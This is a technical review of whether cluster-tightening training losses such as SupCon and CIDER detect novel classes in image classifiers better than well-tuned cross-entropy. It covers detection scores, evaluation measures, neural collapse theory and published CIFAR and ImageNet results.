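# Do cluster-tightening training losses detect novel classes better than well-tuned cross-entropy?

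## The detection task, the competing losses and the measures

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting images into a fixed list of classes while rejecting any image that belongs to none of them. An ordinary image classifier learns from labelled pictures of its known classes and gives every later picture one of those labels, even if the picture shows something absent from its training data. That can be dangerous in a hospital or a self-driving car, so researchers look for ways to make classifiers flag novel classes, which appear only at test time. One popular idea is to change the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Cluster-tightening losses pull the network's internal descriptions of each class into a compact group, in the hope that unfamiliar images will fall outside every group. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has no term that does this explicitly. Researchers still disagree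 about whether classifiers trained with cluster-tightening losses detect novel classes better than cross-entropy classifiers trained with equal care.

### The task

The standard small example uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. A researcher trains a classifier on six of the classes, say airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and ship, then tests it on pictures from all ten. For each test picture, the system returns one of the six labels and a familiarity score. Pictures that score below a chosen threshold count as novel. A good detector gives low scores to the dogs, frogs, horses and trucks, which were not in the training data. Dogs look like cats, and trucks like automobiles, so the difficulty depends on which four classes the researcher holds out. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) follows the usual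 practice of averaging results over five splits of the classes.

The neighbouring field of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag inputs drawn from a different source than the training data. Vaze and colleagues reserve open-set recognition for semantic novelty, meaning a new kind of thing in the picture, whereas OOD detection covers any shift, including low-level changes in how the images look. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that open-set researchers usually hold out some classes of a single dataset for testing, while OOD researchers bring in a second dataset. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the paper behind a shared benchmark, regard the two fields as pursuing essentially the same goal and think that having two names for it has done harm, because each field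 compares its methods only with its own.

Still, the source of the novel images matters. If they come from a second dataset, they may differ from the first in sharpness, colour or framing, and a detector can score well on those differences alone. Vaze and colleagues raise this worry about a common test in which a network is trained on four vehicle classes from CIFAR-10 and then shown bees, porcupines and babies from CIFAR-100. A high score on this test could come from detecting new kinds of object or from detecting differences in image style between the datasets.

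Researchers therefore separate near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which clearly do not. For a classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also consist mostly of objects, as near. They count handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet-1K's thousand classes cover too broad a range to separate near from far clearly by similarity of meaning, so for that dataset they grouped the novel sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet thus partly means "hard for the detectors that existed at the time". The six-and-four split of CIFAR-10 is effectively a near-OOD test, since both groups of pictures come from the same source.

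### Features, logits and cross-entropy

An image classifier has two parts. The first and much larger part turns a picture into a list of numbers, the feature vector. ResNet-18, the small network in many of these experiments, produces 512 of them. A final linear layer then turns the features into one number per known class, the logits. Softmax converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

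p_c = exp(l_c) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

Here l_c is the logit for class c, and the sum runs over all known classes. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, write cross-entropy for one image as

L = −Σ_c y_c log p_c

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Only one term survives, so the loss is minus the log of the probability on the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3.

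Softmax has no output for "none of these". Its six probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, and one of them can be high even when the picture fits none of the classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. Cross-entropy also has no term for the distance between two cat pictures in feature space. The loss depends only on how far the correct logit is above the others, though training may still draw the two pictures together.

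### Losses that tighten clusters

Centre loss is the simplest way to include distance in the training objective. It adds a penalty equal to the squared distance between an image's features and the central point of its class. Prototype losses give each class a representative point, called a prototype, and compute class probabilities from distances to these points instead of from ordinary logits. The version that Genç and colleagues tested combines this kind of distance-based cross-entropy with a centre loss, so the cluster-tightening losses are less distinct from ordinary cross-entropy than their names suggest.

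Triplet loss compares an anchor image with a second image of the same class and a third of another class. The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the second image than to the third by a set margin. Most random triplets soon meet this condition and stop contributing to training, so the rule for picking triplets also needs tuning. Genç and colleagues chose the rule by validation accuracy, which led them to pick triplets at random on CIFAR-10 and to select harder triplets on CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

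Most of the argument over novel classes concerns two more recent losses. Both first rescale every feature vector to length one, which places all images on a unit sphere, where they differ only in direction. Supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) pulls together images in a large batch that share a class and pushes the others away. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIDER, a loss designed specifically for detection. One term in CIDER draws images towards their class prototype, and another spreads the prototypes apart.

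SupCon and CIDER usually act on the output of a projection head, a small extra network that compresses the features to 128 numbers. Neither loss trains a classification layer, so Ming and colleagues fit a separate linear classifier to the learned features to measure closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class test images that the classifier labels correctly.

### Scores

A trained network produces features and, in most cases, logits. Detection also requires choosing a rule that reduces these outputs to a single familiarity score.

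Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest softmax probability, now called MSP. MSP is weaker when there are many classes, because a network may split the probability for a clear photograph of a dog between two similar breeds, making the image seem unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed using the largest logit, called the maximum logit score (MLS), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. In a two-class network, logits of 9 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 1, about 98% and 2%, but the MLS is 9 in the first case and 5 in the second. Vaze and colleagues use MLS because novel images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, and the logits keep much of that information.

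Other scores use distances between features instead of logits. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute the KNN score by rescaling every image's feature vector to length one and measuring the distance from the test image to its k-th nearest training image. A short distance means a familiar image. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. Rescaling discards the feature length, which MLS uses, so the two scores rely on partly different information.

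The Mahalanobis score, from Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures the distance to the nearest class mean. If h is the feature vector, μ_k the mean of class k and Σ the covariance of the features around their class means, the score is

−min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where training images of the same class vary little. The rule assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Real features can violate this. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on theirs and rejected normality. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a later variant, Mahalanobis++, which applies the same formula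 to features rescaled to length one.

### Measures

The most common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random known-class image scores higher than a random novel one. Suppose a detector gives three known images the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two novel images the scores 0.7 and 0.3. The known images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both novel images, while the one at 0.4 scores higher only than the novel image at 0.3. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50%. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for research but slightly removed from practice, where anyone deploying a detector has to pick one.

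FPR95 is the share of novel images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so lower is better. With only three known images, accepting 95% means accepting all three, which puts the threshold at 0.4. The detector then accepts the novel image at 0.7 and rejects the one at 0.3, so FPR95 is 50%.

Papers disagree about which group is "positive", and the choice changes FPR95. Sun and colleagues and Ming and colleagues treat known images as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat novel images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones. In the toy example, the threshold must then rise above 0.7, so the known image at 0.4 becomes a false alarm and FPR95 is 33%, even though the scores are the same. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, AUROC is the same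 under both conventions, provided the sign of the score flips along with the labels. That is one good reason to prefer it when comparing numbers across papers.

Neither measure depends on whether the known images got the right label. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced a measure that does, the open-set classification rate (OSCR). OSCR is a curve that plots, for every threshold, the share of known images that both clear the threshold and have the correct label against the share of novel images that clear it. Suppose the known image at 0.8 has the wrong label. At a threshold of 0.75, no novel image passes, and one in three known images counts as a success. If that label were correct and every score stayed the same, the success rate would double to two in three, while AUROC would stay at 83%. A loss can therefore improve OSCR through better classification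 as well as better detection. At the lowest threshold, the success rate equals closed-set accuracy.

Some researchers summarize the OSCR curve by the area under it. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) argues that these areas may not be comparable across methods. If a method gives many novel images a score of exactly 1, no threshold can reject them, so its curve doesn't reach the low-error region that other methods' curves cover. *GHOST* (2025), a paper on a newer open-set technique, keeps OSCR as its primary measure because the curve shows performance at a chosen operating threshold.

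### What a comparison of detectors compares

A detector consists of a loss, a training recipe and a score. The recipe is everything about training except the loss, such as the number of epochs (passes through the training data), the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the augmentation (random crops and distortions of the training images). Changing any of these can change the detection result.

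The choice of score alone can change AUROC substantially. Hendrycks and colleagues report average AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 90.08% with MSP and 90.22% with MLS, but on Places365, a dataset of scenes, switching from MSP to MLS raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. Zhang and colleagues ran many scores on one ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy on ImageNet-1K. Replacing MSP with KNN lowered near-OOD AUROC from 76.02% to 71.10% and raised far-OOD AUROC from 85.23% to 90.18%. With Mahalanobis distance, near-OOD AUROC was 55.44%, little better than chance. These ResNet-50 results all come from the same trained weights, so a paper that pairs its new loss with KNN and its baseline with MSP could report a rise or fall in AUROC that has nothing to do with training.

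Training recipes also differ. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Sun and colleagues trained the SupCon network for 500 epochs with batches of 1,024 images, following the original SupCon settings, and trained the cross-entropy network for 100 epochs with a different learning-rate schedule. This setup is reasonable for studying the KNN score, which was their main subject, but it doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of training five times as long.

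Holding the score equal is hard because each loss suits some scores better than others. A network trained with triplet loss has no logits, so MSP does not apply to it unless a classifier is added. Genç and colleagues gave each loss a score that suits it and say that their results compare "objective-inference pairings", not losses in isolation. Using one score for every loss can put the losses it fits badly at a disadvantage. The most informative experiments would report several scores for each loss. Equal tuning effort requires comparable searches over settings for every loss, with the choices made on validation data and never on the novel images of the final test.

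If the recipe, score and tuning effort are equal, does changing the loss affect how well a classifier detects novel classes, and does it do so for near-OOD inputs, far-OOD inputs or both?

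## Why tighter clusters might help, and what measured features show

In theory, the same arrangement of features minimizes both cross-entropy and the cluster-tightening losses, so the ideal arrangement gives no reason to expect them to differ in detecting novel classes. The case for the newer losses therefore depends on how close real networks come to that arrangement and where they place novel images, and the training data contain no information about that placement.

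### SupCon and CIDER written out

Both losses work on feature vectors of length one, written z. The product z_i·z_j of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. For one image i in a batch, SupCon is

L_i = −(1/|P_i|) Σ_{j in P_i} log [ exp(z_i·z_j / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(z_i·z_k / τ) ]

P_i is the set of other images in the batch with the same label as i, and k runs over all images in the batch except i. The temperature τ is a fixed number, often 0.1. The bracket is a softmax over the batch. It grows as z_i approaches z_j and shrinks as z_i approaches anything else, which creates SupCon's pull and push. Same-class images also appear in the denominator, so the loss stays above zero even when every class has shrunk to a point.

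CIDER compares each image with one prototype per class, μ_c, which also has length one. Ming and colleagues call its two terms the compactness loss and the dispersion loss:

L_comp = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(z_i·μ_c(i) / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i·μ_j / τ) ]

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i·μ_j / τ) ]

In the first, i runs over the N images and c(i) is the class of image i. In the second, i and j run over the C classes. The full loss is L_dis + λL_comp, with λ = 2 by default so that the terms start at similar sizes.

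Gradient descent does not set the prototypes directly. Each training image moves its class prototype slightly towards its own features:

μ_c ← normalize(αμ_c + (1 − α)z)

Ming and colleagues found that α = 0.95 worked well on CIFAR-10 and α = 0.5 on CIFAR-100. The dispersion term can affect the network only through the current features that enter these averages.

### CIDER's compactness term is a form of cross-entropy

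L_comp is ordinary cross-entropy with a few changes. The usual logit for class c is l_c = w_c·h + b_c, where h is the feature vector, w_c holds the final layer's weights for that class, and b_c is the bias.

1. Drop the bias, leaving w_c·h.
2. Replace h by z = h/|h|. The length of the feature vector no longer matters.
3. Rescale each w_c to length one and rename it μ_c. Every logit is now a cosine, between −1 and 1.
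4. Divide by the temperature, τ = 0.1, which stretches the range to between −10 and 10.
5. Stop learning the μ_c by gradient descent and use moving averages of the class features.

The fourth step matters because cosines alone are too small to produce confident probabilities. With ten classes as far apart as geometry allows, an image exactly on its prototype would get a probability of only 25% without the temperature, compared with 99.99% with it.

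Ming and colleagues note that the final-layer weights of a cross-entropy network can be interpreted as class prototypes. In their test of the fifth step on CIFAR-10, CIDER with learned prototypes had an average FPR95 about five points worse than with moving averages, and its results varied more between runs.

So L_dis is the only term in CIDER with no counterpart in the cross-entropy formula. Even this term differs only in degree, because the denominator of L_comp already pushes each image away from the other classes' prototypes. SupCon resembles cross-entropy less than CIDER does, because the push and pull on each image depend on the other images in the batch.

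### Neural collapse

Plain cross-entropy also produces tight clusters if training lasts long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of networks on seven image datasets for 300 or 350 epochs. Training continued well past the point where the networks labelled almost every training image correctly. In this last phase the features changed in four ways:

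- The features of each class shrank towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all the features, approached equal lengths and equal angles.
- The final-layer weights lined up with the class means.
- The classifier's decision came to match a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse. The class means end up at the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With C classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/(C−1).

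The means cannot spread further because the squared length of a sum of vectors cannot be negative. For C vectors of length one, that squared length equals C plus the sum of the cosines of all C(C−1) ordered pairs, so the average cosine is at least −1/(C−1). The corresponding angle is 101.5 degrees for the six known classes of the CIFAR-10 split, 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 degrees for a hundred. CIDER's dispersion term reaches its minimum exactly when every pair of means is separated by this angle.

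With 100 classes, even the most widely spread prototypes are nearly perpendicular. Random directions in a 128-dimensional space are too, usually within a few degrees, so on CIFAR-100 the best possible spread is hardly better than placing the prototypes at random. A loss term that increases spread can still help if training would otherwise leave the classes bunched together.

### The theorems, and what they assume

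Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved that cross-entropy and SupCon share this optimum. Each loss reaches its lowest value only when every class has collapsed to a point and the points form a regular simplex centred on the origin. The proofs need four assumptions:

- The network is flexible enough to place each training image anywhere in feature space.
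- Every class has the same number of training images.
- The number of classes is at most one more than the number of feature dimensions.
- The feature vectors have a limited length for cross-entropy and a fixed length for SupCon.

One of their corollaries also limits the length of the final-layer weights, as CIDER's compactness term does, so the same optimum holds for that term. At this optimum the weights point along the class means, so using averages as prototypes doesn't change the optimum. The dispersion term also has its minimum there, so CIDER as a whole has the same ideal arrangement as cross-entropy. With a 128-dimensional projection head, the dimension condition holds for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not for ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes.

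Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, extended the result from cross-entropy and squared error to focal loss, which gives extra weight to hard images, and label smoothing, which trains towards slightly softened labels. They also let the optimizer choose features freely and assume balanced classes, and they add weight decay, a penalty on large values. Large networks trained for long enough reached nearly the same test accuracy under all four losses. Zhou and colleagues limit this conclusion to ordinary accuracy and leave transfer and robustness to later work. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved that a SupCon variant that leaves same-class images out of the denominator has the same optimum.

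So any systematic difference between the losses most plausibly comes from the path training takes and where it stops, since it can't come from their ideal arrangement. Graf and colleagues found differences in practice when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps with each loss. The SupCon features lay closer to their class means than the cross-entropy features did, and those means were closer to a simplex. Test error was also lower with SupCon, at about 5.7% against 6.3%.

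Graf and colleagues think the difference comes from how the losses behave during training. When they replaced some training labels with random ones, the time cross-entropy took to fit all the labels grew roughly in proportion to the share that were random. SupCon's time grew much faster, and with enough random labels SupCon never fitted them all. They attribute this to a wrong label disturbing many pairs of images in SupCon but only one image in cross-entropy. That could matter for detection, but none of these experiments included a novel class.

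### Where novel images land

The theorems assume the features can be chosen freely, so they don't model the network. They describe where the training images lie in feature space, but don't limit how the network maps other images into that space.

Suppose two networks are trained on the six CIFAR-10 classes, with dogs left out, and both collapse completely, mapping all training images of a class to a single point. One network maps every dog to the point for cats, while the other maps every dog halfway between the points for cats and deer. Their training losses are identical, but the second network could detect every dog as novel, while the first would classify them all as cats. Only experiments can show which kind of network a given loss tends to produce.

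Features that collapse on the training images may not collapse even on new images of the known classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18's features on CIFAR-10 collapsed on the training set but not on the test set. It also describes settings in which stronger collapse on the training data coincided with worse test accuracy and worse transfer to other tasks.

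Tighter clusters might help by leaving more empty space between known classes. If each class occupies a small region of the sphere and the regions lie far apart, most of the sphere belongs to no class, and an unfamiliar image has more room to fall outside them. Ming and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a network trained on cats and dogs. The fox resembles both, so it should land between them, and a wider gap between the two classes would put it further from either.

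The argument against tightening clusters is that it can discard information needed to detect novel classes. Cats vary in muzzle length, ear shape and build. A classifier trained to separate cats from airplanes and ships doesn't need this variation, and a loss that pulls all cats to one point encourages the network to discard it. But if dogs are the novel class, muzzle length may be what distinguishes them from cats. If the network no longer encodes it, a dog lands in the cat cluster, however much empty space surrounds the cluster. If this argument is right, tightening should do the most damage to near-OOD detection, where novel classes resemble the training classes.

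Experiments on collapse give some support to each side. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained with cross-entropy on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight novel datasets. More collapsed layers were better at detecting novel images, with a correlation of 0.77, but transferred less well to new classification tasks. Layers differ in much besides collapse, however, so the correlation is only weak evidence that collapse improves detection.

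Harun and colleagues' controlled comparisons are more useful. They attached a small extra network whose fixed weights form a simplex. Rescaling its output to length one made the features more collapsed and lowered FPR95 from 68.9% to 65.1%, while classification error barely changed. Fixing the weights instead of training them lowered FPR95 from 74.0% to 65.1%, but it also cut classification error from 15.1% to 12.6%, which makes the gain harder to attribute to collapse.

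Other results from the same experiments don't fit this pattern. Doubling the width of the extra network increased collapse but made detection worse, with an FPR95 of 69.7%. On a small vision transformer, the full method lowered FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% while the features became slightly less collapsed. The plain cross-entropy baselines also did about as badly as random scores, which would give an FPR95 of 95%. VGG17 had 94.9% and ResNet-18 had 97.4%, so improving on them is only weak evidence that the method would beat well-tuned cross-entropy.

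Harun and colleagues also found that FPR95 was 6.7 points worse with squared error than with cross-entropy. The two losses share an optimum in theory, but that does not guarantee equal detection after a training run of ordinary length (100 epochs here).

Rescaling may cause some of the improvement in detection that is usually attributed to tightening. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, connected better detection with features rescaled to length one. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) later reported competitive detection after only 60 epochs with ResNet-18 and 100 with ResNet-50, without any specialized loss. They argue that rescaling frees the length of the feature vector from the constraints of collapse, so the features keep more information. Harun and colleagues cite this work as evidence that collapse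 helps detection, while Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, cite it as evidence that collapse hurts. Rescaling is only the second step in the derivation above, and a researcher can add it to cross-entropy without adopting SupCon or CIDER.

Yang and colleagues make the most developed case against collapse. They study training sets whose images all come from one setting, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. Because every image shares that setting, features that identify it don't help tell the classes apart, and cross-entropy doesn't train the network to keep them. On six of their eight datasets, the learned features varied in only about as many directions as there were classes.

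Yang and colleagues prove a bound that shows how this can hurt detection. They split each feature vector into a part that lies in the main class directions and a remainder. If known and novel images look alike in the first part and have very small remainders, their KNN scores must have nearly the same distribution, so a KNN detector cannot separate them well. Similar bounds hold for MSP and other scores computed from the logits. It is less clear how often both conditions hold. In 38 of 40 train-test splits, novel images had larger remainders than known ones on average, so the remainders still carried some information about novelty.

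Their remedy is to train the network to imitate parts of DINOv2, a large vision model trained on varied images without labels. With ResNet-50, this lowered far-OOD FPR95 by 12.9 points on average for KNN and by 11.6 points for the Mahalanobis score. The gain may come as much from DINOv2's knowledge of other kinds of image as from the looser features.

DINOv2's own features had an FPR95 of 1.1% on images from other settings and 81.2% on held-out classes from the same setting. This complicates the simple argument against tightening, under which tightening should do the most harm on similar classes, because these rich features failed on those classes without any training on the class labels. Detecting a similar novel class seems to require some class structure as well as some variation within classes.

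Harun and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Kornblith and colleagues that some alternatives to cross-entropy yield less transferable features. Transfer results like this are only indirect evidence about detection, because good transfer requires a network to distinguish novel classes from one another, while detection only requires it to distinguish them from known classes. For example, if dogs and horses were novel classes and a network mapped them all to a single point far from the known classes, it would detect them perfectly but transfer badly because it couldn't tell them apart.

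### Why cross-entropy might already be enough

Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tend to detect novel classes better, and they give two reasons to expect cross-entropy alone to detect them well.

The first is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right on 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss, so a network that minimized it with unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues reason that a classifier with lower test error should be closer to this ideal, so its low confidence should be a more reliable sign of a problem, and that novel images should get low confidence.

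The last step does not follow, because calibration depends only on the classifier's predictions for images of known classes. If a perfectly calibrated six-class network were changed to call every dog, a novel class, a cat with 99% confidence, it would still be perfectly calibrated on the known classes.

This behaviour would not be strange, because cats look more like dogs than the other five known classes do, and a network that has become very good at separating cats from those classes may also grow more confident about dogs. A calibrated network can also give useless scores. If the six classes are equally common, a network that assigns each class a probability of one in six for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its MSP has an AUROC of 50%.

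The argument also gives no reason to prefer one loss over another, because it would apply to CIDER's compactness term, which is itself a cross-entropy over class probabilities. And the argument concerns probabilities, whereas Vaze and colleagues got their best detection from MLS, which uses logits.

Their second reason does concern logits. For an image of class c, and leaving out the bias, the cross-entropy loss is

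L = −w_c·h + log Σ_j exp(w_j·h)

Suppose the network has two classes and the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the other. The loss is 0.13, and doubling the length of the feature vector h doubles the gap and cuts the loss to 0.02. If the correct class's logit is instead 2 lower, the loss is 2.13, and doubling the length raises it to 4.02 while halving it lowers the loss to 1.31. Training thus lengthens the feature vectors of images that the network classifies easily and shortens those of images it gets wrong. If novel images resemble the ones it gets wrong, they will have short vectors and small logits.

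Vaze and colleagues checked this on the six-and-four split of CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. At the start of training, features of known and novel test images had similar lengths. During training, the features of known images grew considerably more than those of novel images. This happened with both 128 features and two. Feature length alone, ignoring direction, was a remarkably good detection score.

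This argument is stronger than the one from calibration because a measurement on novel images supports it. It still depends on novel images being difficult for the network, and a dog that the network mistakes for a clear example of a cat would get a long vector.

SupCon and CIDER rescale features so that only their direction is trained. Ming and colleagues also observe that known images have longer features, but they see this as a problem for detectors based on distance. Long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions, so a known image may be further from the other known images than a novel one is. Rescaling removes this problem, but it would also remove part of the signal that MLS uses.

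### Angles measured on CIFAR-10

Ming and colleagues measured how the three losses arrange features on the CIFAR-10 test set. Spread is the average angle between the prototypes of two classes, so larger is better. Tightness is the average angle between an image and its own class prototype, so smaller is better. Separation is how much farther novel images are from their nearest prototype than known images are from theirs. All values are in degrees.

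| Training loss | Spread | Tightness | Separation from CIFAR-100 | Average separation, five novel datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2 | 24.5 | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| SupCon | 75.5 | 22.1 | 23.9 | 29.9 |
| CIDER | 87.5 | 21.4 | 31.4 | 42.5 |

CIDER's clusters are only about 3 degrees tighter than those of cross-entropy, while its classes are 20 degrees further apart. "Cluster-tightening" is therefore a somewhat misleading name for what these losses do on CIFAR-10. Ming and colleagues attribute CIDER's detection results to the wider separation between classes.

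Tightness and separation together give a rough idea of where novel images land. In the cross-entropy network, they are about 37 degrees from the nearest prototype. The halfway point between two typical classes is at 34 degrees, so novel images lie roughly midway between two classes, as in the fox example. With CIDER, they are about 64 degrees from the nearest prototype, well beyond the halfway point at 44. A point equally far from all ten CIDER prototypes would be at about 68 degrees, so the typical novel image is close to the middle of the arrangement and resembles no particular class.

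The gains vary with the kind of novel image. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, moving from cross-entropy to SupCon added 17 degrees of separation, and moving from SupCon to CIDER added under 8. On house numbers, a far-OOD set, the same steps added 27 and 14 degrees.

The spreads cannot be compared directly with the theoretical 96.4 degrees, because Papyan and colleagues subtract the overall mean of the features before measuring angles, while Ming and colleagues compute cosines between the raw prototypes. An offset shared by all classes makes raw angles smaller without affecting the centred ones. If ten class means formed a perfect simplex and shared an offset 0.9 times the simplex's radius, at right angles to it, the raw angle between any two would be 67 degrees, the same as the value for cross-entropy. We therefore cannot tell from the raw figure whether the cross-entropy network was far from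 collapse. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* likewise finds that known-class clusters line up closely with the classifier's weights once the features are suitably centred.

A second obstacle is that the last block of a standard ResNet ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its features are never negative. As Graf and colleagues point out, the angle between two vectors without negative entries cannot exceed 90 degrees, so no loss could bring the raw class means at this layer to 96.4 degrees. The output of a projection head usually has no such limit. Ming and colleagues define CIDER's embeddings as the rescaled output of its projection head, but they don't say which layer they measured in the cross-entropy network, so the largest possible angle may have differed among the three networks.

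Neither problem undermines the separation figures, which compare known and novel images within the same network. But separation is nearly a detection score itself, so it confirms that CIDER's features suit a distance-based detector without showing that wider spread is the cause. The table has only three networks, so any other property that improved in the same order would explain the result equally well.

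The cross-entropy network's shorter training might explain some of the 8 degrees of spread by which it trails SupCon. Ming and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs, and SupCon and CIDER for 500. Papyan and colleagues found that their networks, trained for up to 350 epochs, went on collapsing long after they had fitted their training labels. Training length cannot explain the further 12 degrees between SupCon and CIDER, since those two had the same number of epochs, batch size and learning rate.

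## What the inventors of the losses reported

In 2022 and 2023, the researchers who built detectors on SupCon and CIDER reported large gains over cross-entropy. In one comparison, a network trained with SupCon accepted 11% of novel images as familiar, compared with 29% for one trained with cross-entropy. But the SupCon and CIDER networks also trained on five to ten times as many image views. The loss and training recipe work well together, but we can't tell from these results how much of the gain comes from the loss.

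### SupCon and cross-entropy with the same score

Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each loss and used the KNN score for both networks, which removes the problem of mismatched scores. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

| Novel images | Cross-entropy | SupCon |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 27.97 | 2.42 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 18.50 | 1.78 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 24.68 | 20.06 |
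| Textures | 26.74 | 8.09 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 47.84 | 23.02 |
| Average | 29.15 | 11.07 |

SupCon did better on all five sets, although the gain on iSUN was small. Average AUROC rose from 94.55% to 97.93%, and closed-set accuracy also rose, from 94.21% to 95.07%.

SupCon also outperformed cross-entropy when the Mahalanobis score was used instead of KNN, with an average FPR95 of 16.52% against 37.94%. On iSUN, however, cross-entropy did much better, with an FPR95 of 6.02% against 33.60% for SupCon.

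Sun and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. With KNN, switching from cross-entropy to SupCon lowered average FPR95 from 54.68% to 38.47% and raised AUROC from 84.37% to 90.91%. Only textures became harder to detect, with FPR95 rising from 10.90% to 15.55%. Accuracy also rose from 75.08% to 79.10%, so some of the gain may come from a better classifier.

Better accuracy cannot explain much of the gain on a third network, DenseNet-101. Its CIFAR-100 accuracy was 75.08% with cross-entropy and 75.21% with SupCon, but its FPR95 was 37.27% for SupCon with KNN, compared with 55.96% for the best plain cross-entropy result. That cross-entropy result used ODIN, a score that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before taking the top softmax probability. The published results don't include cross-entropy with KNN for this network, so the comparison changes both the loss and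 the score.

All five CIFAR test sets are far-OOD, and three consist of scenes. Sun and colleagues also ran a harder test, using CIFAR-100 as the novel set for networks trained on CIFAR-10. SupCon with KNN had an FPR95 of 38.83% on this test, more than three times its far-OOD average. They report the test only for SupCon, so it doesn't show how SupCon compares with cross-entropy on near-OOD images.

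### CIDER on CIFAR-100

Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and tested it on the same five kinds of novel image. The best score they tried for cross-entropy was the energy score, the log of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. It usually lies close to the largest logit, so it behaves much like MLS. They scored SupCon and CIDER with KNN. Each cell below gives FPR95, then AUROC, and the last row is recalculated from the rows above.

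| Novel images | Cross-entropy, energy | SupCon, KNN | CIDER, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 66.91 / 85.25 | 39.23 / 92.78 | 23.09 / 95.16 |
| Places365 | 81.41 / 76.37 | 80.74 / 77.58 | 79.63 / 73.43 |
| LSUN | 59.77 / 86.69 | 48.99 / 89.30 | 16.16 / 96.33 |
| iSUN | 66.52 / 84.49 | 74.99 / 82.69 | 71.68 / 82.98 |
| Textures | 79.01 / 79.96 | 57.15 / 88.35 | 43.87 / 90.42 |
| Average | 70.72 / 82.55 | 60.22 / 86.14 | 46.89 / 87.67 |
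| Average without LSUN | 73.46 / 81.52 | 63.03 / 85.35 | 54.57 / 85.50 |

On average, CIDER accepted 24 fewer novel images per hundred than cross-entropy did, and 13 fewer than SupCon. But on Places365 and iSUN, cross-entropy had a higher AUROC than CIDER, and on iSUN it also had a lower FPR95. CIDER's advantage came from house numbers, textures and LSUN.

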